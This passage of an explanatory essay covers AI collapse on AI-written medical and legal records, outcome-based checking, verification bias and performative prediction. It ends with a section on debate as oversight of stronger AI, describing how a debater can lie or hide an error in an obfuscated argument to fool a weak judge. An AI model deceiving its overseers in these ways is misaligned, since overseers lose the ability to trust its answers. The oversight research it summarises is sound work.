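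The model-written reports recovered much less. With 25% real data, they used only 43 different words, or 93 with filtering, down from several thousand at the start. He and colleagues conclude that real data and filtering together effectively preserve diversity, but these figures don't support that for text with 25% real data. They recommend at least 50% to 75% real data. Among generated X-rays, the share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70% without real images. A mixture with 50% real images kept the share at 53%, but the patients' ages drifted away from the real distribution even with 75%.

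After four generations without real data, the model in the same experiment had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones. A developer who tested it on recent records, all written by similar AI, would wrongly think it almost perfect.

A loop with no real data is an extreme case. To reproduce it, a hospital would have to discard every report written by a person, let AI write all the new ones without correction, train the next AI only on those, and repeat this several times. He and colleagues acknowledge that they accelerated the process and that contamination may be more gradual in practice. Their main experiments show which information disappears first, but not how soon a real hospital would lose it. The experiments that mix in real data are more relevant, though the mixture closest to practice depends on how much of the record AI now writes.

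### How much AI-written text the records contain

The best measurements in medicine concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports on a health system that gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included text from it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 26,583 of 315,242 notes, or about 8%, were AI-generated in a network of emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions had adopted a scribe, but this figure doesn't measure the share of notes.

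These measurements suggest that people still wrote most notes in 2025 at the institutions studied. The share written by AI has probably risen since then, and these institutions may not be typical. The figures cover notes of conversations, so they do not show how many diagnoses or X-ray reports began as an AI's answer.

Even a single rewrite by AI can remove detail. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared human-written notes with versions rephrased by language models. The rephrased notes were shorter and easier to read, but they used more general terms and tended to leave out mentions of anatomical spaces and medical devices. If hospitals trained later models on such notes, some specialist detail would be missing from their training data.

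Legal records are harder to measure because courts receive documents from many kinds of authors. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed US federal lawsuits filed by people without a lawyer. Once generative AI was widely available, 13.9% of the complaints these people wrote without a standard form had the style of AI-written text, after correcting for false positives. This is weak evidence about documents written by lawyers, and no evidence about the relevance labels that train document review software. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with citations that AI had invented. Some came from lawyers, so professional review does not always catch errors, even ones that a search of a legal database would expose.

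AI has spread further in medical publishing, where *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of papers in a large biomedical archive were written with LLM help by the end of 2025. But help with wording does not make a paper's data synthetic, and it does not make a clinical note's content synthetic if the note accurately records what a patient said.

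### Doctors as filters

In the main experiments by He and colleagues, nobody corrected a model's output before the next model learned from it. In a hospital, though, a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis or add a finding that the AI missed.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study the effect of checking synthetic data before training on it in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their theory, a model generates data, a verifier (a person or a better model) accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on the accepted items. They also tried this method with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits were clearer than at the start, whereas without one they had badly deteriorated.

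But the improvement is limited, because in the long run the model converges on what the verifier believes, including any mistakes. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. A doctor who honestly accepts or rejects an AI's diagnoses would therefore keep the AI from degenerating into nonsense, but would also slowly pull a better AI towards the doctor's own level. The retraining rule for an AI that copies its labels had the same consequence.

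A verifier with narrow experience can also speed up the loss of rare cases. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider organisations such as hospitals that cannot pool their data, so each judges synthetic data against its own. If a hospital that mostly treats older people keeps only the AI-written cases that look typical of its records, it will discard accurate descriptions of childhood diseases as errors. Qiao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such selection drives variety towards zero even if the hospital keeps all its earlier data. Their partial remedy is for several hospitals to build a shared standard of comparison without exchanging records.

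Developers can instead try to remove AI-written text with a detector. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the share of real data that remains:

real share after filtering = α(1 − e₁) / [α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂]

Here α is the real share before filtering, e₁ is the share of real records the detector wrongly removes, and e₂ is the share of AI-written records it lets through. Suppose the detector removes 10% of the real records and lets through 30% of the AI-written ones. If people wrote 80% of the records, filtering raises the real share to 92%. If they wrote only 20%, filtering raises it to 43%, which is below the minimum that He and colleagues recommend. The detector is least adequate when AI wrote most of the records, which is when the developer needs it most, so it would be better if hospitals recorded who or what had written each note.

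Little is known about how well doctors filter AI drafts in practice. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that few studies have compared real drafts with the notes clinicians signed.

### What a real scan preserves

In most research on model collapse, the model generates the whole training example. In radiology, the AI supplies only the report or the label, and the scan still comes from a real patient. The R2GenGPT experiment is strong evidence that real scans alone won't keep the AI accurate, because the model was given real X-rays throughout and its reports still collapsed. If the training reports stop mentioning a type of tumour, the model learns to ignore it, however clearly it shows on the scan.

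*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Wu and colleagues in which a model repeatedly refitted to its own labels loses part of the original signal. In radiology, de Almeida, Messiou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical machine learning operations*, warn that model collapse can also occur when a model generates the ground truth for training.

Once a disease has disappeared from a closed loop of generated reports, the later data can't bring it back. But a hospital that has kept its scans can have someone label them again, as long as a specialist can still recognise the disease or a biopsy result is available.

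Doctors' corrections and old records also make it unlikely that a hospital's AI would end up with a vocabulary of 94 words. They offer much less protection for rare diseases. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 films a year and 10 of them show a rare condition that its AI always misses. Its radiologists recognise the condition 70% of the time when they read a film carefully, but they accept 80% of the AI's answers unchecked. Each case then has a 14% chance of being labelled correctly. That gives an average of 1.4 correct labels a year, and a 22% chance of none.

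The hospital has 10 real scans of the condition, but most are mislabeled, so a model trained on these records would keep missing it. The condition disappears here for a different reason than in the sampling example.

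## Checking AI against outcomes instead of expert opinion

If biopsies later confirmed the rare condition in those ten patients, the hospital could correct the labels on their scans, even though neither its AI nor most of its radiologists had recognised it. Outcome labels don't require anyone who reads scans better than the AI. That removes the main limit of expert labels, but only for tasks that have an outcome. The AI can also influence who gets tested and what happens to them.

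### A second measurement

A heart ultrasound shows structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve or a weak heart muscle, fairly directly. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signals, is cheaper and much more common, but cardiologists find the disease harder to recognise on it. If they labelled the ECGs, many labels would be wrong.

Researchers at Columbia University got around this with EchoNext, an AI that reads ECGs but learned from ultrasound results. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that they used more than a million pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals. In a comparison described in The Loh Down on Science's *AI's on Pulse Patrol*, EchoNext was right 77% of the time and cardiologists 64%. When the cardiologists could see EchoNext's risk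 score, they reached 69%, still below the AI alone, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*.

AJMC (2025) notes that the labels still depended on clinicians' interpretation, which may have introduced unknown bias. But a clinician who can read an ultrasound can check the AI even if they can't find the disease on an ECG themselves.

### Treatment advice without outcomes

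Tests of AI treatment advice seldom use outcomes. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) examined 789 evaluations of language models that involved treatment. In 702 (about 89%), the ground truth came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment that included real patients' outcomes.

One of their examples shows how this can penalise a better answer. An 87-year-old woman was taking diltiazem for her heart and furosemide for the leg swelling that the diltiazem caused. Her physician recognised the side effect, replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and both the swelling and her heart condition improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on medical literature and guidelines, recommended more furosemide. A grader who checked only for agreement with the guidelines could have preferred that answer.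 This single case doesn't show how often guidelines are misleading.

Kaul and Khurshid also calculate how little a model's agreement with physicians shows about its accuracy. In 5,105 HealthBench cases, GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 3,380 of them. Even if they were right every time they all agreed, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on who was right in the other cases.

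One recommendation is to train an AI on long-term patient records and test whether it can predict the results of past randomised trials. The trial results would serve as ground truth, although many trials are small or exclude the kinds of patients doctors usually treat.

### The MASAI trial

Breast cancer screening provides one of the best checks of AI against outcomes so far. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the AI-supported group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists'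 reading workload.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

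| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the trial was not large enough to show superiority.

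The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it depends on how the researchers counted cancers. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published figures imply about 338/(338 + 82) with AI and 262/(262 + 93) without it. That makes 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number.

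Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest would be cancers that standard reading missed and that caused no symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those would only do harm. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they started, which is somewhat reassuring. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. Kaul and Khurshid point out that earlier randomised trials found screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer less worthwhile than doctors had expected.

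The trial tested radiologists working with an AI, so it can't show how well the AI would do alone. Because the radiologists saw the AI's marks, their judgments weren't independent, but they didn't need to be for a check against outcomes. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a tumour that later caused symptoms, it counted as a miss, whereas a comparison of their answers would have recorded an agreement.

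### Waiting for the answer

The final MASAI results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined. The trial used version 1.7 of the AI Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It showed no improvement on interval cancers, where the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%.

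The newer version was better at detecting cancers found at screening, which are mostly ones that radiologists can see, but no better at detecting the ones they had missed. A developer who had only the first comparison would have reported clear progress. Some interval cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram at all, so no version could have found every one.

The delay between a prediction and its outcome matters most when the AI is changing quickly or has started to fail. Froomkin and colleagues warn that long delays make it harder to notice that the patients or their diseases have changed since the AI was trained. Hospitals can use earlier signs, such as the number of cancers found at screening, but these depend more on the judgment of the radiologists and the AI than later outcomes do.

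### Cancers that nobody looks for

Suppose 10,000 people go for screening and 100 of them have cancer. An AI flags 400 people, including 85 of those with cancer. The hospital biopsies those 400 and sends the other 9,600 home. Its records now contain 85 cancers, all flagged by the AI, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be 100%. The figure falls to 85% when the other 15 cancers cause symptoms, but only if the hospital learns of the diagnoses, which it may not if those patients have moved to another city.

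This is called verification bias, and it arises when people's earlier results affect how likely they are to get the definitive test. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that this test may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone. In research on thyroid nodules, for example, pathologists can generally examine only the nodules that surgeons remove. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026) says this is the most frequent source of bias in the studies it reviews, and that results for AI trained and tested on patients who had surgery are likely to be too optimistic.

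The hospital could test a random sample of the people whom the AI cleared. But missed cancers are rare, so the sample has to be large. If the hospital tested 1,000 of the 9,600, it would find 1.6 cancers on average, and there is a 19% chance that it would find none. Each cancer in the sample stands for 9.6 in the whole group, so one or two cancers make a large difference:

| Cancers found in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity |
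|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 19 | 82% |
| 3 | 29 | 75% |

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) shows the same problem in a simulation of 5,000 people. About 50 of the 2,500 who scored low on the test being evaluated also got the definitive test, and between zero and four of them were ill. After a standard correction, the evaluated test's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 in five runs on the same data. A researcher who saw only one run could have judged the test nearly worthless or good.

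Following everyone for two years, as in MASAI, avoids the small sample but introduces a milder inconsistency. Flagged patients get a biopsy, while the others count as healthy if no cancer is found in that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for positive results than for negative ones can inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

Another option is to look where the AI and the radiologists disagree. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers invited women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but the AI had scored in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to get an MRI or not. This can find cancers that radiologists missed but, like discrepancy analysis, it can't find errors they share with the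 AI.

EchoNext has a similar gap, because its training pairs could come only from patients who had an ultrasound. In a small pilot study, 73% of the participants it rated as high-risk had unrecognised heart disease, but that figure doesn't show how common such disease was among people with low scores.

In court, a judge's decision can determine whether an outcome exists. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) points out that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved on release. Researchers call such data selective labels.

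Suppose an AI gives 100 defendants the same score, and a judge releases 70 of them, of whom 14 commit another offence. If the 30 who stayed in jail were like the others, the reoffending rate for the whole group, had everyone been released, would be 20%. But the judge may have noticed something in court that was not in the AI's data. The rate could then be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 30 would have offended, to 44%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only a range of possible results when the judge has extra information. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice is unrelated to how they would behave, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

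### Predictions that change the outcome

An AI's prediction may affect whether a patient survives, but it doesn't affect a biopsy result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

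Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Radiotherapy raises the survival of those with fast-growing tumours from 20% to 40% and does nothing for the others.

| | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | Survival after the centre adopts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the model | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

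The AUC rises even though twenty more patients die within six months. The model gave low scores to the patients with fast-growing tumours, and more of them now die, so its scores separate survivors from non-survivors better than before.

The AUC would also rise if the centre had previously treated nobody and used a model to choose who should get an effective treatment, but patients would then be better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They show that the harm depends on the old policy and the effect of the treatment, and that even a very accurate model can still cause it.

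Checking calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, would reveal the change in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But if the centre retrains the model on the new data, it will predict 20%, and the discrepancy will disappear. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of this. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. Retrained on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some such patients.

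Conversely, a useful model can look inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of dangerously low blood pressure, doctors treat all of them early, and only 20 develop it. If the treatment prevented the other 40 cases, the model was right, but a developer who compares its predictions with the outcomes will think it exaggerates the risk threefold. Balcarcel and colleagues note that the models that lead to the most successful treatment can therefore look the least accurate.

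Researchers use the term performative prediction for any prediction that influences what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the usual measure of how badly such a model does:

performative risk(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, ℓ is the penalty for an error, and D(θ) is the data that result once people use the model. Unlike in an ordinary test, the data depend on which model the developer chooses, so a model can reduce its penalty either by predicting better or by causing what it predicts.

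*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) measured this effect in an experiment. Over five rounds, 201 people made choices that an AI supposedly predicted, and learned after each round whether the prediction was right. The method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behaviour.

Retraining does not always lead a model astray. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the average outcome has one part that is independent of the model and another that is proportional to the model's prediction. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes based on its quality alone, and promotion adds half of whatever the model predicted. Starting from a prediction of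 10 minutes, successive rounds of retraining give 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. If promotion has the same proportional effect on every video, all the predictions eventually double and the ranking is still correct. Hardt proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions makes retraining settle in this way even when the model's influence is very strong.

The ranking can fail if the influence differs between cases. If promotion had no effect on a better video, worth 12 minutes, that video would stay at 12 and rank below the first one, which is at 20. Medical treatments often help some patients more than others, as in the radiotherapy example, so a retrained model may settle on stable predictions that don't rank patients by how ill they were before anyone acted on its advice.

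One remedy is to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment, such as survival with ECMO and survival without it. Another is to run a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to use the model or not and compares how their patients do. Predicting outcomes for each treatment requires data on similar patients who received each one, and trials are expensive and slow.

### When the AI also chooses the treatment

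Those data might stop arriving in the second scenario from Froomkin and colleagues, in which AI takes over treatment as well as diagnosis. If the AI always recommends a particular drug for some type of cancer, nobody gets new evidence on how well radiation treats that cancer.

Suppose that before the AI began choosing treatments, the drug had worked for 60% of patients and radiation for 22 out of 40, or 55%. With so few patients, radiation's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The AI chooses the drug for the next 10,000 patients, and 6,000 recover. Its predictions are excellent, and the hospital now knows the drug's success rate to within about one percentage point, but it has learned nothing more about radiation. If radiation's true success rate is 65%, about 500 more patients would have recovered with it, and the hospital can't tell this from its outcome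 data.

When many doctors choose treatments, some will prefer radiation, and their patients can be compared with those treated differently. The comparison is imperfect because doctors may give radiation to patients who are more or less ill than average. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that human medicine has a similar problem, since ethics can rule out control groups for patients with deadly diseases. But a single AI used everywhere could remove even the variation in treatment that comes from doctors making different choices.

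They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It could try a bad move millions of times without harming anyone, and the rules always determined who had won. A hospital can't let an AI learn by giving patients random treatments. It can run a trial when there is real doubt about which treatment is better, but only if someone has noticed that doubt.

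Froomkin and colleagues also point out that doctors can change their goals. A doctor who sees that a drug leaves patients exhausted can give more weight to side effects. An AI trained to maximise five-year survival will keep doing that unless someone changes its goal.

### What the record leaves out

An AI can learn only from recorded outcomes, and the record may measure the wrong thing. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. It used healthcare costs as a substitute for need. Costs are objective and easy to collect, but a patient who has trouble getting care costs little, however ill they are. The algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

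The colonoscopy studies of lost skill measured doctors' detection rates, which have a related weakness. Kaul and Khurshid note that finding as many polyps as possible isn't necessarily best for patients, because some polyps grow too slowly to cause harm. A doctor or an AI could therefore have a higher detection rate without preventing more deaths.

No biopsy or scan can settle whether a patient has depression. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) compares three ways of labelling it, using the records of 644,387 adults at US community health centres. The first label was a diagnosis in the patient's record, the second was a score of 26 or 27 out of 27 on a questionnaire that patients fill in about their symptoms, and the third required both. Tonge and Adams trained a separate model on each kind of label.

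All three models performed poorly, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.64, but they relied on different information. Anxiety was the only consistently important predictor. Demographic features were very important in the model trained on doctors' diagnoses and much less so in the other two. One explanation is that the diagnosis-trained model had partly learned which kinds of patients doctors tend to diagnose. Its AUC was slightly higher, so a developer comparing only AUCs might have chosen it.

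Patients' answers aren't a perfect standard either, since poor sleep and tiredness can come from other illnesses. But they disagree with doctors' diagnoses often enough that the choice between the two matters. In an earlier study cited by Tonge and Adams, primary care doctors had diagnosed depression in only 37.7% of the patients with high questionnaire scores. Collecting more records would not show which label is right.

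### Outcomes in law

If an AI tells a client that she has a 70% chance of winning a lawsuit and she loses, the advice may still have been good, because about 30 out of 100 clients with that chance would lose. Testing the figure would require many similar cases with the same forecast. Even with 100 cases and a correct forecast, the number of wins could easily be anywhere from 61 to 79. Lawsuits also differ in their facts, judges and opposing lawyers, so finding 100 similar ones would be difficult.

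Many disputes never produce a verdict. If 900 out of 1,000 clients settle, the developer can check the AI's forecasts only on the other 100. Those 100 are unlikely to be typical, because two sides that agree about their chances have a good reason to settle. The AI might be right about most of the easy disputes and wrong about most of the hard ones, and the developer would see only its record on the hard ones.

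The developer could use the settlement amounts instead, but the AI may influence those. If both sides consult the same system and it values the claim at $100,000, they will probably settle for about that much. The estimate will look accurate even if a court would have awarded twice as much.

A verdict also differs from a biopsy as an outcome. A pathologist's diagnosis doesn't change whether a tumour is benign, but a court's ruling that a contract is void settles the matter for the parties unless a higher court reverses it. In *Helling v. Carey*, the court held ophthalmologists liable even though they had followed the custom of their profession. A lawyer who told them beforehand that they would probably win could still have been giving sound advice. An AI that predicts rulings well is useful to clients, but predicting rulings is a different skill from judging which side has the better legal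 argument. If judges start to consult the AI, their rulings will also become AI-influenced labels.

Froomkin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in criminal law, in which a system trained on biased police records sends officers to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily. The officers make more arrests there, and the arrests appear to confirm the system's predictions.

Some legal work has a clear outcome. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and court records show whether a document arrived before the deadline. These checks catch embarrassing errors, but they are a poor measure of the quality of the advice.

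### Which tasks have a usable outcome

Professional tasks differ in whether an outcome exists, how soon it arrives and whether the AI affects it. The times are approximate.

| Task | Outcome | How soon | How the AI can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a cited case exists | Entry in a legal database | Minutes | It can't |
| Finding heart disease on an ECG | Ultrasound | Days to weeks | It influences who gets an ultrasound |
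| Finding cancer on a mammogram | Biopsy, or a later diagnosis | Weeks for flagged patients, years for the rest | It influences who gets a biopsy |
| Predicting dangerously low blood pressure | Blood pressure | Hours | Doctors treat the patients it flags |
| Choosing a cancer treatment | Survival and side effects | Months to years | It determines which treatment produces any data |
| Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend | New offence, if the judge releases the defendant | Months to years | It influences who is released |
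| Advising a client to sue or settle | Verdict or settlement | Months to years | It influences whether there is a verdict, and the size of a settlement |
| Judging whether a document is relevant | Usually only another reviewer's opinion | No later outcome | Reviewers may see its answer first |

Outcomes that arrive quickly aren't always good checks on an AI. Blood pressure readings arrive within hours, but they are hard to interpret once doctors have acted on the AI's prediction. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, take up to two years to appear, but they are more informative because the AI's answer doesn't determine whether a tumour is there.

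Outcome checks work best for questions about what is already true of a patient, such as whether she has a tumour. They are weaker for advice about what to do, because nobody sees what would have happened if she had chosen differently. No later event shows whether a document was relevant, so someone has to judge the AI's answer directly, even if the AI is better at the task than they are.

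## Debate and other ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system

A lawyer who checks an AI's relevance decisions, or a radiologist who has to approve a diagnosis before any biopsy, must judge the AI's answer directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to help people judge answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Two equally capable AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides which won.

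The models take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and each can respond to the other's last argument. In the simplest version, the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is −1, so a model can gain only at the other's expense. Developers train both models on these rewards, and over many debates the models learn to make whatever arguments win. The method works only if true arguments win more often than false ones.

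### A debate about a lung nodule

Suppose a CT scan shows a solid nodule (a small round spot), 8 mm wide, in a patient's right lung. Model A argues that the patient needs further tests for cancer, and model B argues that the nodule is harmless. The judge is a general doctor who couldn't tell from the scan alone which model is right.

B points out that a report from two years ago already mentions a nodule in the same place, and that doctors usually treat a solid nodule as harmless if it hasn't grown for two years. A replies that it has grown, because the old report gives its width as 5 mm. A round nodule that grows from 5 mm to 8 mm wide has about four times the volume ((8/5)³ ≈ 4.1). B answers that the old measurement was wrong and the nodule was 8 mm wide then too. A then names the image on each scan where the nodule is widest and asks the doctor to measure it in both.

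The doctor measures the nodule in both images with the on-screen ruler. If the widths are 5 mm and 8 mm, A wins. The doctor still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer, but does know that B's main reason for doing nothing was false. If the patient had no earlier scan, the debate might have depended on whether the nodule's edge looks suspicious, which a general doctor can't judge reliably.

### Why honesty should have an advantage

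*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea behind debate as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. B's story had to fit everything on both scans, but A could refute it with one measurement that contradicted it.

The opponent also saves the judge from having to search for errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse the case of a person with only one AI and no opponent, who checks parts of the AI's argument and rejects the whole argument as soon as one check fails. They prove that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected, because people make mistakes when they check.

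Suppose an AI writes a discharge summary with 20 statements, one of which is wrong. A doctor who checks five at random has a 25% chance of including the wrong one. Checking all 20 would include it, but if she mistakenly rejects 2% of correct statements, she would also reject about a third of error-free summaries. An opposing AI that knows where the error is can point to it, so she has to check only that statement.

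Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how far this could go. A judge who can do only quick calculations, and who hears from one expert, can settle the problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class is believed to be much larger and covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical PSPACE problem is whether a statement of this form is true:

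∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … ∀xₙ φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

It can be read as the claim that, in a game between A and B, A has a first move x₁ such that, whatever reply x₂ B makes, A has a next move x₃, and so on until A wins. The formula φ defines what counts as a win. With 40 moves and two options for each, there are about a trillion possible games. The judge needs to see only one, in which both players make their best moves, and check φ at the end. If the statement is true, A can win whatever B does, and if it is false, B can win whatever A does.

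The result assumes the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistake in the final check. Real models and doctors meet neither condition, so the result shows what debate could achieve in principle, not how accurate a real debate would be.

### Arguments too long to search

In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more specific weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose B gives a 100-step argument that the nodule is harmless, based on subtle measurements of its texture. One step is wrong. A can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and would have only a 1% chance of picking it by challenging a step at random. If the judge lets A win just by asserting that there is an error somewhere, A could defeat every long argument, including the correct ones.

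Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a reply. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim. The estimator doesn't have to find the bad step. If it gives each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%, it has already allowed for about one error, and a prover that doesn't know where the error is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

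"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimated probability of each step don't change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step is necessary isn't stable. If it has 100 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. At 99% each, the chance falls to 37%. An argument for a diagnosis is more likely to be stable if it rests on several separate pieces of evidence, such as growth, smoking history and a blood test.

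### Hidden documents and missing skill

The best-known positive result comes from a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others. Two models read a short story and debated questions about it for a judge who could not read it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without one. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

These judges could have answered many of the questions themselves if they had read the story, so the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the text too. Another 2024 study, from Google DeepMind, used weaker AI models as judges and added mathematics, coding and logic tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not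 consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

Both kinds of handicap occur in medicine and law. A physician with ten minutes to review a 400-page record, or a lawyer with a million emails to review, is in much the same position as Khan's judges, and a debate that turns up the right page could help a lot. A general doctor looking at a CT scan has all the information but lacks the skill to interpret it, and Khan's figures provide little evidence about whether debate would help in that case.

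In 2025, Joshua Engels and others studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. They calculated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising the next stronger one, would succeed when the last system was 400 points above the first overseer. The success rate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, and it fell as the gap grew. Recchia and colleagues point out that the debated questions did not get harder as the models got better, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers.

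### Human judges and weaker AI judges

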